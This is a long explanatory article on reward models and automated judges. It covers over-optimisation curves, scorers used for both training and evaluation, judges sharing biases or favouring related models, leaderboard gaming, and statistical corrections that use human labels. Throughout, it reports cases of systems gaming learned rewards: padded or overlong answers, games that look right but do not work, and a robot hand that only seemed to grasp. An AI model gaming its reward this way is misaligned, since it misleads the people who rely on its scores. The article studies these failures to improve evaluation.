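Defenders of reward models can reply that every alternative also depends on someone's choices. This is clearly true of human panels. The participants who favored attractive faces were one such panel, and rewording their instructions changed how strongly they favored them. Replacing a biased reward model with people like those whose preferences it was trained on would leave the bias in place.

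Written criteria also depend on who or what produces them. Mittal and colleagues drew their criteria for code partly from a language model's descriptions of differences between outputs and partly from annotators who read examples, and they call these criteria rough dimensions, not definitive standards of quality. HealthBench's criteria reflected its physicians' assumptions so closely that one criterion would have penalized a correct statement about a Japanese cough syrup.

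The reply is less convincing as a reason to leave those choices inside a reward model. Cai and colleagues needed more than 100,000 generated images to discover that HPSv2.0 favored men, whereas anyone could read a written criterion that awarded points for showing a man and object to it. Readers can also notice when a list of criteria leaves something out, although that takes more thought. Written criteria have less of an advantage when a learned judge applies them, because a judge that favors confident writing may still favor it when the only criterion is accuracy.

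## What happens when systems are trained against the judge that ranks them?

A judge's errors do more damage once a developer uses its scores to choose outputs. The simplest method is best-of-n sampling, in which a system writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one.

Suppose a reward model's score equals the true quality for 99 percent of answers, and their quality ranges evenly from 0 to 10. The other 1 percent are padded answers with a quality of 2, and the reward model gives each of them a 12. These errors hardly matter when answers are chosen at random, because the average score is 5.1 and the average quality is 5.0. The table shows what happens when the developer has more answers to choose from.

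| Answers to choose from | Average score of the chosen answer | Its average quality | Chance that it is a padded one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 1% |
| 4 | 8.2 | 7.8 | 4% |
| 16 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 15% |
| 100 | 11.2 | 4.9 | 63% |
| 500 | 12.0 | 2.1 | 99% |

Choosing the answer that the reward model scores highest out of 16 improves quality a great deal. With 100 answers and the same reward model, the chosen answer is on average slightly worse than a random one, although its score is more than twice as high. An answer with a very high score is either very good or badly overrated, and a large enough batch nearly always contains an overrated one.

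Reinforcement learning has the same effect and can take it further. Each update makes high-scoring kinds of answers more common, so the system may end up writing answers that it would almost never have produced at the start and that nobody has tested the reward model on.

### Summaries optimized too far

Stiennon and colleagues saw this in 2020 when they trained a series of models to summarize Reddit posts against an early version of their reward model, varying the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Labelers then compared each model's summaries with human-written ones.

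The summaries improved with light optimization against the reward model but got worse with more, even though the reward model predicted that people would like them better. For the most heavily optimized models, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences.

The team also tested whether ROUGE is more reliable than reward models under optimization. They used best-of-n sampling with up to 2,048 summaries per post and chose the winner by ROUGE or by one of three reward models. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so the comparison is fair even though ROUGE and the reward models have different scales. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level under ROUGE than under any of the reward models, and fell faster after the peak.

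The later reward models had an advantage because the team had trained them partly on comparisons of summaries optimized against earlier versions. Their training data therefore already included some of the mistakes that optimization produces.

### Gao and colleagues' stand-in for people

Tracing the whole rise and fall with human labels would be expensive, because every point on the curve needs many comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a model in place of people. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and called it the "gold" reward model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90 percent of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and recorded both the proxy and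 gold scores as optimization proceeded.

To measure how far optimization had gone, they used the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original. This is the average, over the optimized model's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. For best-of-n it is approximately log n − (n−1)/n, so nobody has to measure it. Gao and colleagues worked with its square root, d, and found that two simple curves fit the gain in gold score:

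$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimization later lowers it. Both depend on the proxy and the optimization method.

If α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n gain is 0.8d − 0.2d². It peaks at 0.8 when d = 2, which corresponds to about 147 answers per prompt, and falls back to zero at d = 4, or about 24 million answers per prompt.

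On the same curve, the gain is 0.6 at both d = 1 and d = 3, so choosing the best of about 6 answers gives the same quality as choosing the best of about 22,000. But the proxy score keeps rising, roughly in proportion to d once optimization is well under way. A leaderboard that used the proxy as its judge would therefore put the system that chooses from 22,000 answers far ahead of the one that chooses from 6.

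The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently and peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The same two numbers would put that peak at about 20, although the fitted values differ between the methods. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the original model for the same improvement, so d isn't a fair way to compare the two methods. They look much more alike when measured against the proxy score. The formula can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

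Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and the curve then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Several other results bear on how much optimization a reward model can take:

- Larger proxies allowed higher gold scores and had a smaller β.
- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more data helped.
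- A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.
- A penalty for moving away from the original model worked like stopping early. It didn't give a better gold score at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

### Why the curve turns down

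Some of the gap between proxy and gold scores is just selected noise. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with variances V_q and V_e. If optimization raises the proxy score by s, the expected rise in quality is

$$s \cdot \frac{V_q}{V_q + V_e}$$

With equal variances, only half of any improvement in the score reflects better quality. But under these assumptions quality always rises with the score, so this kind of noise can't explain why the gold score eventually falls.

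Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy that has learned to reward length will keep rewarding it long after extra words stop helping. The padded answers in the first example are an extreme version of this.

The experiment's main weakness is its gold standard, InstructGPT's reward model. That model predicted held-out labelers' choices only about 70 percent of the time, and because it is the same type of network as the proxies, it may share some of their errors. An answer that exploits a shared error would look like a real improvement, so with people as judges, quality might peak sooner than these curves suggest. The experiment also leaves out cases in which labelers choose an answer that only appears to do what they want.

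### What later work has changed

*Direct Preference Optimization* and similar methods need no separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall, and the curve used for reinforcement learning fitted it well, with half the error of a simple quadratic. The paper used win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of a gold score, so its measure of the decline also came from a model. Correcting for answer length during training didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

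Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how preference data affects over-optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one: the best achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theory, the gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of answer quality, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and nobody can expect to do better than the best of the answers they have information about. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of m answers improves only as √(2 log m).

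They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the rule explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold score, a plain logarithm explained 99.0 percent, and growth in proportion to the amount of data explained 57.1 percent. These data rule out proportional growth but barely distinguish the rule from the logarithm. The pattern also held with a third of the labels flipped at random.

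Under the rule, more data delays over-optimisation, but very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 10,000 improves results as much as going from 10,000 to about 280,000. The amount of optimisation should also grow only with the logarithm of the data, since optimising more than that risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested any of this with human preferences.

### One scorer for training and for results

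These experiments revealed the decline because they also used a second scorer or human judges. If a paper reports only the scores of the reward model used to train the system, readers can't see whether a similar decline occurred.

In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied this question for image inpainting, in which a model fills in a missing part of a picture. They generated 16 candidates for each prompt, used a scorer to pick the best and worst, and trained the inpainting model on those pairs with Direct Preference Optimization. They did this with each of nine scorers, then evaluated the results with the same nine. Their term for a scorer used in both training and evaluation in the same experiment is "oracle reward model". They also had the pictures rated by GPT-4, which was not used in training.

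The table shows results for one inpainting model, BrushNet, on the BrushBench benchmark. The ensemble picks pairs by the average ranking across all the scorers.

| Scorer that picked the training pairs | HPSv2 score | PickScore score | HPSv3 score | GPT-4 rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 27.51 | 22.13 | 5.75 | 79.4 |
| HPSv2 | 27.82 | 22.14 | 5.98 | 79.9 |
| PickScore | 27.32 | 22.25 | 5.75 | 82.7 |
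| Ensemble | 27.80 | 22.23 | 6.07 | 82.2 |

HPSv2 gives its highest score to the model trained on its own choices. It scores the PickScore-trained model below the untrained one, although GPT-4 rated the PickScore-trained model highest. The newer HPSv3 also scores the HPSv2-trained model above the PickScore-trained one, so using it instead of HPSv2 would not have matched GPT-4's ranking of these two.

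When Shen and colleagues trained the inpainting model BrushNet for longer on HPSv2's choices, the scores from HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and a predictor of attractiveness all improved, but GPT-4's ratings fell sharply in the later stages. They attribute the drop to HPSv2's bias toward bright light, vivid colors and lots of detail, which pushed BrushNet's already vivid pictures too far. A second inpainting model, FLUX.1 Fill, makes plainer pictures, and its HPSv2-trained version got GPT-4's highest ratings. Whether a scorer's bias does harm therefore depends partly on the system being trained. GPT-4 is also a learned judge and has its own biases.

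*CogEvol* (2026), a company report, presents models that write interactive web pages for teaching, including small games. During reinforcement learning, vision-language models judged the pages from screenshots. When the team put more games into the training data, the generated games got worse by 12.1 points out of 100. They looked good in the opening frame but didn't work, and nothing in the reward checked whether a game responded to the player.

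The team then added a program that opens each page in a browser and operates its controls. They retrained from the same starting point on the same data, and this time the games improved by 5.8 points. They also rescored a larger model that they had trained with the old reward. Its games had dropped about 10 points under the screenshot judge, but the drop was 36 points with the browser test, so an evaluation based on the training judge would have hidden most of the damage.

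The new scorer is again both the training reward and the benchmark. By that benchmark, none of the 500 pages written by the company's larger model failed outright, while Claude Opus 4.8 had 19 failures. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Claude, which had no training on that browser test. Human testing gives the fix some outside support. The share of pages that testers found unusable fell from 25 to 10 percent, but they looked at only 24 pages before the fix and 30 after.

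### A different judge can have the same weakness

The obvious remedy is to train with one judge and evaluate with another. This works only as far as the two make different mistakes.

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter language model with different rewards. These included GRM-LLaMA-3B, a scalar generalized reward model, and PrefBERT, their own small scorer, which was trained on 1-to-5 ratings and compares each answer with a reference. GPT-4 and four people who didn't see the models' names rated the results.

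| 3-billion-parameter model | GPT-4's rating (1–5) | Human rating (1–5) | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with GRM-LLaMA-3B | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| Trained with PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| Before this training | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| Trained with ROUGE | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |

GPT-4 rated the model trained with GRM-LLaMA-3B as its reward model highest of those trained by reinforcement learning, just ahead of the one trained with PrefBERT. Human raters ranked the GRM-LLaMA-3B model second to last of the seven models they saw. Its answers had grown longer during training until they reached the maximum length by step 60. GPT-4 hadn't supplied the training reward, but it apparently shared the reward model's bias toward long answers.

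The human ratings may be biased, because all four raters were among the paper's authors, who had an interest in promoting their own scorer, and a 710-word answer is easy to recognize even without a name on it. Some of the overall human averages also don't match the paper's figures for its three datasets. But the model trained with GRM-LLaMA-3B came last or second to last on each dataset, so its low ranking doesn't depend on how the authors averaged the ratings.

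When two judges share a weakness, using one to select answers also inflates the other's scores. Suppose that answer quality and the errors of both judges each have a standard deviation of 1, and that the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5. If a developer uses the first judge to pick the best of 100 answers, the chosen answer's quality is on average 1.77 above the mean, but the first judge scores it 3.55 above. The second judge, which had no part in the choice, scores it 2.66 above the mean, overstating the real improvement by half.

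Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) measured this problem in machine translation in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. They call it metric interference, which occurs when developers use the same metric, or related ones, to tune a system and to evaluate it. They studied two common practices, filtering training data with a metric and using one to help choose the system's final translation. Both strongly distorted the scores of individual translations, even under metrics that nobody had optimized for directly. Related metrics are likely to share errors because many were trained on the same human ratings and use similar networks.

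Pombal and colleagues also propose a correction, MintAdjust. On the 2024 WMT test set, it ranked translations and systems more accurately than the leading metrics for most language pairs, especially among strong systems.

### Judges that favor their relatives

A prompted judge can favor a system that nobody deliberately trained against it. The simplest case is a judge that scores its own answers. When the developers of MT-Bench tested for this in 2023, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percent higher than people did, and an early version of Claude gave its own answers one about 25 percent higher. GPT-3.5 did not favor its own answers, and the developers had too little data to be sure that the other two models' results showed self-preference.

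Less obvious cases arise because developers often train new models on text written by stronger ones. *Preference Leakage* (2025) examines what happens when the judge is related to the stronger model, meaning that they are the same model, one descends from the other, or both belong to the same model family. Across several models and benchmarks, judges favored new models trained on text from a model related to the judge.

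This bias is hard to spot from outside. It is obvious when a GPT model judges another GPT model, but when it judges a small open model from an unrelated company, that model may have been trained on GPT's answers, and its developer may not say so. The paper finds that this bias is harder to detect than those researchers had already identified in language-model judges. A team with no intent to cheat will have the problem without noticing if it uses the best available model both to write its training data and to judge its results.

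Deliberate gaming is possible too, and a reply that ignores the question altogether has won high scores from an automatic judge.

### Public leaderboards

Developers can also optimize for leaderboards based on human votes, such as Chatbot Arena, even though these have no learned judge to exploit. This affects learned judges too, because researchers validate many of them against the Arena.

One method is selective submission. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model on the Arena and publish only the best result, and that Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will, on average, be about 20 points too high by chance. The model with that rating would appear to beat an equally good rival 53 percent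 of the time.

The Arena's organizers disputed several of the paper's claims. They argued that a company that submits more models for testing isn't getting unfair treatment, since every provider is free to submit them. This addresses the charge of favoritism better than the statistical problem, because a ranking with open rules can still overrate whoever submits the most models. The overrating due to luck should shrink if the published version keeps collecting new votes.

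Collecting new votes doesn't correct for models being tuned to voters' tastes. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in the Arena, describing it as optimized for conversation, and it ranked second. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. Singh and colleagues found that training on Arena data improved a model's results much more on similar prompts than on an unrelated test. They warn, in a passage that Gehrmann quotes, that providers may overfit to a single leaderboard "without genuinely advancing the technology in meaningful ways".

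A company might reply that the whole point is to give voters what they like. That defense is reasonable if voters' tastes match those of the eventual users, but weaker if a style wins votes in a short, anonymous comparison and becomes tiresome after a week of use.

### Do learned scores hold up better than formulas?

Defenders of reward models can point out that any measure, including human judgment, fails under enough optimization. Gao and colleagues recall an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand, trained on people's choices, learned only to look as though it was grasping a ball. Gehrmann considers a reward model that nobody can exploit "likely impossible". On this view, measures should be compared by how much optimization they can take before they fail, and Stiennon and colleagues' results clearly favor reward models over ROUGE.

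Li and colleagues found the opposite when people rated their model's answers. Training with ROUGE left the model about as good as before, while training with GRM-LLaMA-3B made it much worse. This isn't good evidence that ROUGE is robust, because the ROUGE reward rose by only 0.05 during training and the model probably learned very little from it. Training with the reward model drove the answers to the length limit. Stiennon and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving each metric the same number of summaries to choose from.

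Their reward models also had a better chance of success than GRM-LLaMA-3B because they had been trained on the same kind of summary they scored, including some by already optimized systems. Li and colleagues applied GRM-LLaMA-3B, an existing general-purpose reward model, to question answering and other writing tasks. So the evidence supports a narrower claim than the defenders need: a reward model built for a task can withstand more optimization than word-overlap metrics can, but a general one may not.

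It may also be harder to notice when a system exploits a learned score. Systems trained on word overlap wrote clumsy sentences that any reader could spot, but the 710-word answers were tidy and well formatted, and GPT-4 rated them above the answers of every other model trained by reinforcement learning.

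## How can a benchmark use a learned judge and stay trustworthy?

A learned judge can compare thousands of outputs for the price of a few hundred human labels, but collecting more of its judgments doesn't remove its biases. Benchmark designers can measure those biases by having people label a random sample of the outputs, then use the measurements to correct the judge's overall result.

### Combining many verdicts with a few labels

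Suppose a benchmark wants to know how often people would prefer system A's answer to system B's. For each prompt, let h be 1 if a person prefers A and 0 if not, and let j be the same for the judge. The average of h equals the average of j minus the average of j − h, which is the judge's error. The judge's average comes from a large set of N prompts without human labels, and its error comes from a small set of n prompts with them:

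$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{judge only}} j \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labeled}} (j-h)$$

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues presented this approach for any kind of machine prediction in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). Chaganty and colleagues had proposed an essentially equivalent method in 2018 for metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE.

For example, the judge picks A on 58 percent of 10,000 prompts. On another 400 prompts, the judge picks A 60 percent of the time, while people pick it 54 percent of the time. The judge therefore overrates A by 6 points, and the corrected win rate is 58 − 6 = 52 percent.

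The correction is unbiased no matter what mistakes the judge makes, as long as the labeled prompts are a random sample from the same source as the rest and their answers come from the same two systems.

### How much the judge adds

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. If the judge and people disagree on 30 percent of the labeled prompts, the error j − h is +1 on 18 percent of them, −1 on 12 percent and 0 on the rest, which gives it a variance of 0.296. The standard error of the corrected win rate is then

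$$\sqrt{\frac{0.58\times 0.42}{10{,}000}+\frac{0.296}{400}} = 0.028$$

or 2.8 points. The 400 human labels alone would have given 54 percent with a standard error of 2.5 points, so adding 10,000 verdicts made the result less precise.

When two systems are closely matched, the plain correction beats the human labels only if the judge disagrees with people on fewer than about a quarter of prompts. Even the most accurate reward model in Wang and colleagues' 2026 comparison disagreed with Chatbot Arena voters on 29 percent of pairs.

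Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) fixed this problem in *PPI++* by giving the judge an adjustable weight λ:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar h_{\text{labeled}} + \lambda\,(\bar j_{\text{judge only}} - \bar j_{\text{labeled}})$$

Setting λ = 0 leaves the judge out of the estimate, and setting λ = 1 gives the plain correction. The best weight is higher when the judge's verdicts correlate more strongly with people's. In the example, the best weight is about 0.38, so the estimate is 54 + 0.38 × (58 − 60), or 53.2 percent, with a standard error of 2.3 points.

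That is as precise as about 470 human labels, a gain of 17 percent. Judging millions more prompts would raise the gain only to 18 percent, because the judge can multiply the effective number of labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. Here ρ² is 0.155. If the judge and people each preferred A half the time and still disagreed on 30 percent of prompts, the gain would be limited to 19 percent.

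Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, uses simulations to derive a rule of thumb that a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. When the two systems are evenly matched and the judge favors neither, those thresholds correspond to about 82 and 72 percent agreement with individual people. By this rule, the judge in the example is too poor to use, and so are most judges of open-ended chat.

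### Dorner and colleagues' limit

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that a judge no better than the system it evaluates can at most halve the number of human labels needed, however many verdicts it supplies. If the judge's rate of agreement with the true labels is at least 50 percent but no higher than the system's true score, such as the share of its answers that are correct, then the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels (ρ²) can't exceed one half.

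Suppose a system answers 90 percent of questions correctly and the judge's marks are also right 90 percent of the time. In the best case, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers in every 100 but also rejects 10 correct ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. The squared correlation between the judge's marks and human labels, ρ², is then 0.44, and combining the judge's marks with 400 human labels gives at most the precision of 720 human labels alone.

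The result applies to unbiased estimates, right-or-wrong scores and labels collected at random. Dorner and colleagues extend it to judges that give probabilities, but only for the prediction-powered estimate. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system it evaluates could reduce the number of labels needed by up to three quarters. The reduction can also be larger where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

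The theorem doesn't apply to the win-rate example, because the judge's 70 percent agreement is higher than A's score of 54 percent. The general limit of 1/(1 − ρ²) does apply, and it is stricter there. If the two models were evenly matched, a judge that favored neither would have to agree with individual people more than 85 percent of the time to cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, and people rarely agree with each other that often.

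Dorner and colleagues also measured how much a judge could reduce the number of labels needed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench. With right-or-wrong verdicts, the reduction stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, found a gain in the same range for product search. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments of 60,000 queries to 30 labeled ones lowered the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, which is equivalent to having about 48 labels. The first 3,000 judged queries provided nearly all of the benefit.

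Later work has tried to get around the theorem's conditions, for example by accepting a little bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) does this by keeping estimates of the judge's error rates within a plausible range. This lowered the mean squared error by up to 9 percent compared with similar methods. A version that treats confident and unconfident verdicts separately lowered it by up to 30 percent compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when human labels were scarcest, but still modest.

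A benchmark could save far more labels by trusting the judge without correction, but that is safe only if the judge is good. Han and Kim already had human votes, and they needed them to tell their two reliable judges from GPT-6 Luna, which often failed to pick the same winner as the human voters.

### Corrections based on error rates

Another way to correct a judge comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. It uses two rates from the labeled prompts: q_A, the judge's agreement with people where they prefer A, and q_B, its agreement where they prefer B. If p is the judge's win rate for A on the large set, the corrected win rate is

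$$\hat\theta = \frac{p+q_B-1}{q_A+q_B-1}$$

In the example, q_A is 78 percent and q_B is 61 percent, so the corrected win rate is 48.8 percent. The denominator, called Youden's J, is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Here it is 0.39, so dividing by it makes random errors about 2.6 times larger.

| Method | Estimated win rate for A | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 verdicts | 58.0% | 0.5 points |
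| People alone, 400 labels | 54.0% | 2.5 points |
| Plain prediction-powered correction | 52.0% | 2.8 points |
| Best-weighted prediction-powered correction | 53.2% | 2.3 points |
| Error-rate correction | 48.8% | about 6 points |

Only the uncorrected judge puts A clearly ahead, and the human labels suggest that it is biased towards A.

The three corrections rank in the same order of precision beyond this example. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples, the plain prediction-powered correction is more precise than the error-rate correction unless the judge is perfect. For yes-or-no verdicts, the best-weighted version is as precise as any standard method can be under the same assumptions.

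They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of systems, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. In each of 1,000 repetitions, they used a random tenth of the votes, between 41 and 49 per pair, as the human labels. A 90 percent interval should contain the true win rate in about 90 percent of repetitions. In several comparisons, intervals from the judge alone never contained it. Best-weighted intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 points wide. Error-rate intervals always contained it but were 76 to 96 points wide, which makes them almost useless.

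The judges don't seem to have helped much, even with the best weighting. An interval computed from the 41 to 49 human votes alone would be about 23 to 26 points wide by the usual formula.

### When the labels come from a different system

The one advantage of the error-rate correction is that it can sometimes reuse old labels. Suppose a judge passes 80 percent of good answers and rejects 80 percent of bad ones. If half of a system's answers are good, the judge passes half of them, so its overall score is unbiased. If a new version gives good answers 70 percent of the time, the judge passes 62 percent. A prediction-powered correction using the old labels would estimate zero bias and leave the score at 62 percent, while the error-rate correction would recover the correct 70 percent.

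This works only if the judge makes the same errors on both versions. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the error-rate correction for judges. Its method stays valid on new data when verdicts depend only on whether the answer is correct, but judges also respond to length, confidence and familiar style, which differ between systems.

Suppose systems A and B both give good answers 60 percent of the time. The judge passes 80 percent of A's good answers and 20 percent of its bad ones. B writes more persuasively, so the judge passes 85 percent of its good answers and 30 percent of its bad ones. The raw scores are 56 for A and 63 for B. If the benchmark has labels only for A and applies A's error rates to both systems, the corrected scores are 60 and 72, which widens B's false lead from 7 points to 12. A prediction-powered correction that reused A's labels would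 also be wrong, with scores of 60 and 67.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the error from shared labels grows as Youden's J shrinks. In one test, two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. On the biology questions, a comparison with shared error rates favored the wrong model with high confidence. On math questions, J was higher and differed less between the models, and the corrections worked better.

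Fiedler recommends checking J separately for every system before sharing labels between them. That check requires labels for every system, so sharing saves much less labeling than promised. A benchmark that ranks systems is therefore safer if it collects a fresh random sample of labels for each one and applies the prediction-powered correction with the best weighting.

A judge's error rates are also useful for pass-or-fail decisions. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) test whether a system's failure rate is below a limit. If the limit is 25 percent and the judge flags 80 percent of failures and 20 percent of acceptable answers, it would flag 35 percent of answers from a system exactly at the limit. A system passes only if its flagged share is far enough below 35 percent to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. The test limits the chance of certifying an unsafe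 system, but it rejects more safe systems than prediction-powered methods do.

### New systems need new labels

New and stronger systems are the hardest to judge without human labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that, in an extreme case, a benchmark that uses the judge's answers as the key ranks systems in reverse order. This happens on questions with two possible answers when every system is right wherever the judge is right, and also on some questions the judge gets wrong. The ranking reverses because every improvement on the judge counts as an error.

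Real systems are rarely better so uniformly, but less extreme cases occur. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers to score the ten best models on MMLU, the ranking changed a lot, even though the judge answered 79 percent of the questions correctly.

The number of human labels a benchmark needs depends mostly on how close the systems are. It takes about 625 labels for a 54% win rate to be two standard errors above an even split, and about 2,500 for a 52% win rate. A judge as good as the one in the example would reduce the 625 to roughly 530. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives formulas for choosing the numbers of human and judge ratings in advance, based on how well one predicts the other. If the budget is too small to cover every pair, it makes sense to spend it on systems next to each other in the ranking and to report the rest as tied where the data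 can't separate them.

A small sample of human labels can be enough when the differences between systems are large. Divekar describes a company that ranked three versions of a search system using 8,400 judgments by a language model and 100 human labels, which took experts two hours. The language model alone had overrated all three versions and couldn't tell them apart. A later experiment with real customers confirmed the combined ranking.

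### Correcting for answer length

Prediction-powered inference corrects the total error without identifying its cause. The developers of *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* instead removed one known bias and needed no human labels to do it. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, which in simplified form is

$$P(\text{judge prefers the system}) = \sigma(s + \ell L + d)$$

Here s is the system's general advantage over the baseline, L is how much longer its answer is, ℓ is the effect of length and d adjusts for the prompt. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with L set to zero, as if both answers were equally long. If s is 0.2, the extra length adds 0.6 and d is zero, setting L to zero lowers the predicted win rate from 69 to 55 percent.

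Correcting for length raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena to 0.98. This is good evidence that the correction worked for that benchmark and the systems of the time, but it doesn't show that length is always a distraction.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* reports that correcting a judge for length can make the best outputs harder to find. This happened on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings, where longer summaries were usually better (the correlation between length and rating was 0.79). It also happened on Nectar, a set of ranked chat answers, where the correction lowered the share of the top two answers found from 58 to 52 percent. However, GPT-4 ranked the Nectar answers, so those rankings may have a length bias themselves.

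People's votes may also reflect things other than quality. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested how well crude predictors could reproduce various sets of labels without access to the quality the labels were meant to measure. In paired comparisons, MT-Bench's human votes were the easiest to reproduce. One explanation the paper offers is that people choosing between open-ended answers largely prefer longer ones.

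A length-controlled win rate therefore measures something slightly different from a raw one, and a benchmark should publish both. If a system's rank changes a lot between the two, human labels on its longest answers would show whether readers value the extra text.

### Choosing the judge, or several

A benchmark's judge should not be used to train the systems it ranks, because over-optimisation can raise the judge's score without improving the answers. Even a judge that wasn't used in training may share the training reward's biases. For example, GPT-4 rated Li and colleagues' 710-word answers highly, although a different model had supplied the training reward.

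Excluding judges made by the same company as a ranked system isn't enough to prevent bias, because a judge's company is a poor guide to which systems it will overrate. In Han and Kim's study, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favored systems from their own companies more than human voters did. But Claude Haiku 4.5 judged Anthropic's systems less favorably than voters did, and GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, strongly favored them.

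Many benchmarks hope to cancel such biases by combining judges from several companies. Kohli (2026) measured how much independent information a panel provides in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, they are worth

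$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0 percent of items, and its best member was right on 71.8 percent. On two other sets of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. Most of the test items let annotators choose from a short list of answers, but Kohli also found that the panel's nine votes were equivalent to only two on RewardBench's pairs of chat answers.

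A panel can still protect a benchmark that has picked a bad judge. Han and Kim found that when judges from two companies agreed on which of two systems was better, the share of correct conclusions rose on average from 80 to 90 percent. All of the gain came from filtering out mistakes by one judge, Luna. Luna reached a conclusion on 14 of the 23 pairs of systems and was right about 7. When a second judge, Haiku, agreed with Luna, the conclusion was right for 7 of 8 pairs, but the two had no agreed conclusion on the other 15.

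Combining Haiku and Flash-Lite, the two good judges, gave no improvement because both were wrong about the same pair. Only human votes could distinguish this case from the one with Luna. A benchmark that has human labels will probably benefit more from using them to choose the best judge than from adding judges. Without labels, a small panel is a reasonable precaution, but unanimous agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the judges can share the same errors.

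### Freezing the judge and refreshing it

Scores from different dates are comparable only if the judge stayed the same. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warned that scores for single answers are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. Commercial providers update and retire their models, so benchmark maintainers should name an exact version or use a model whose weights they can keep.

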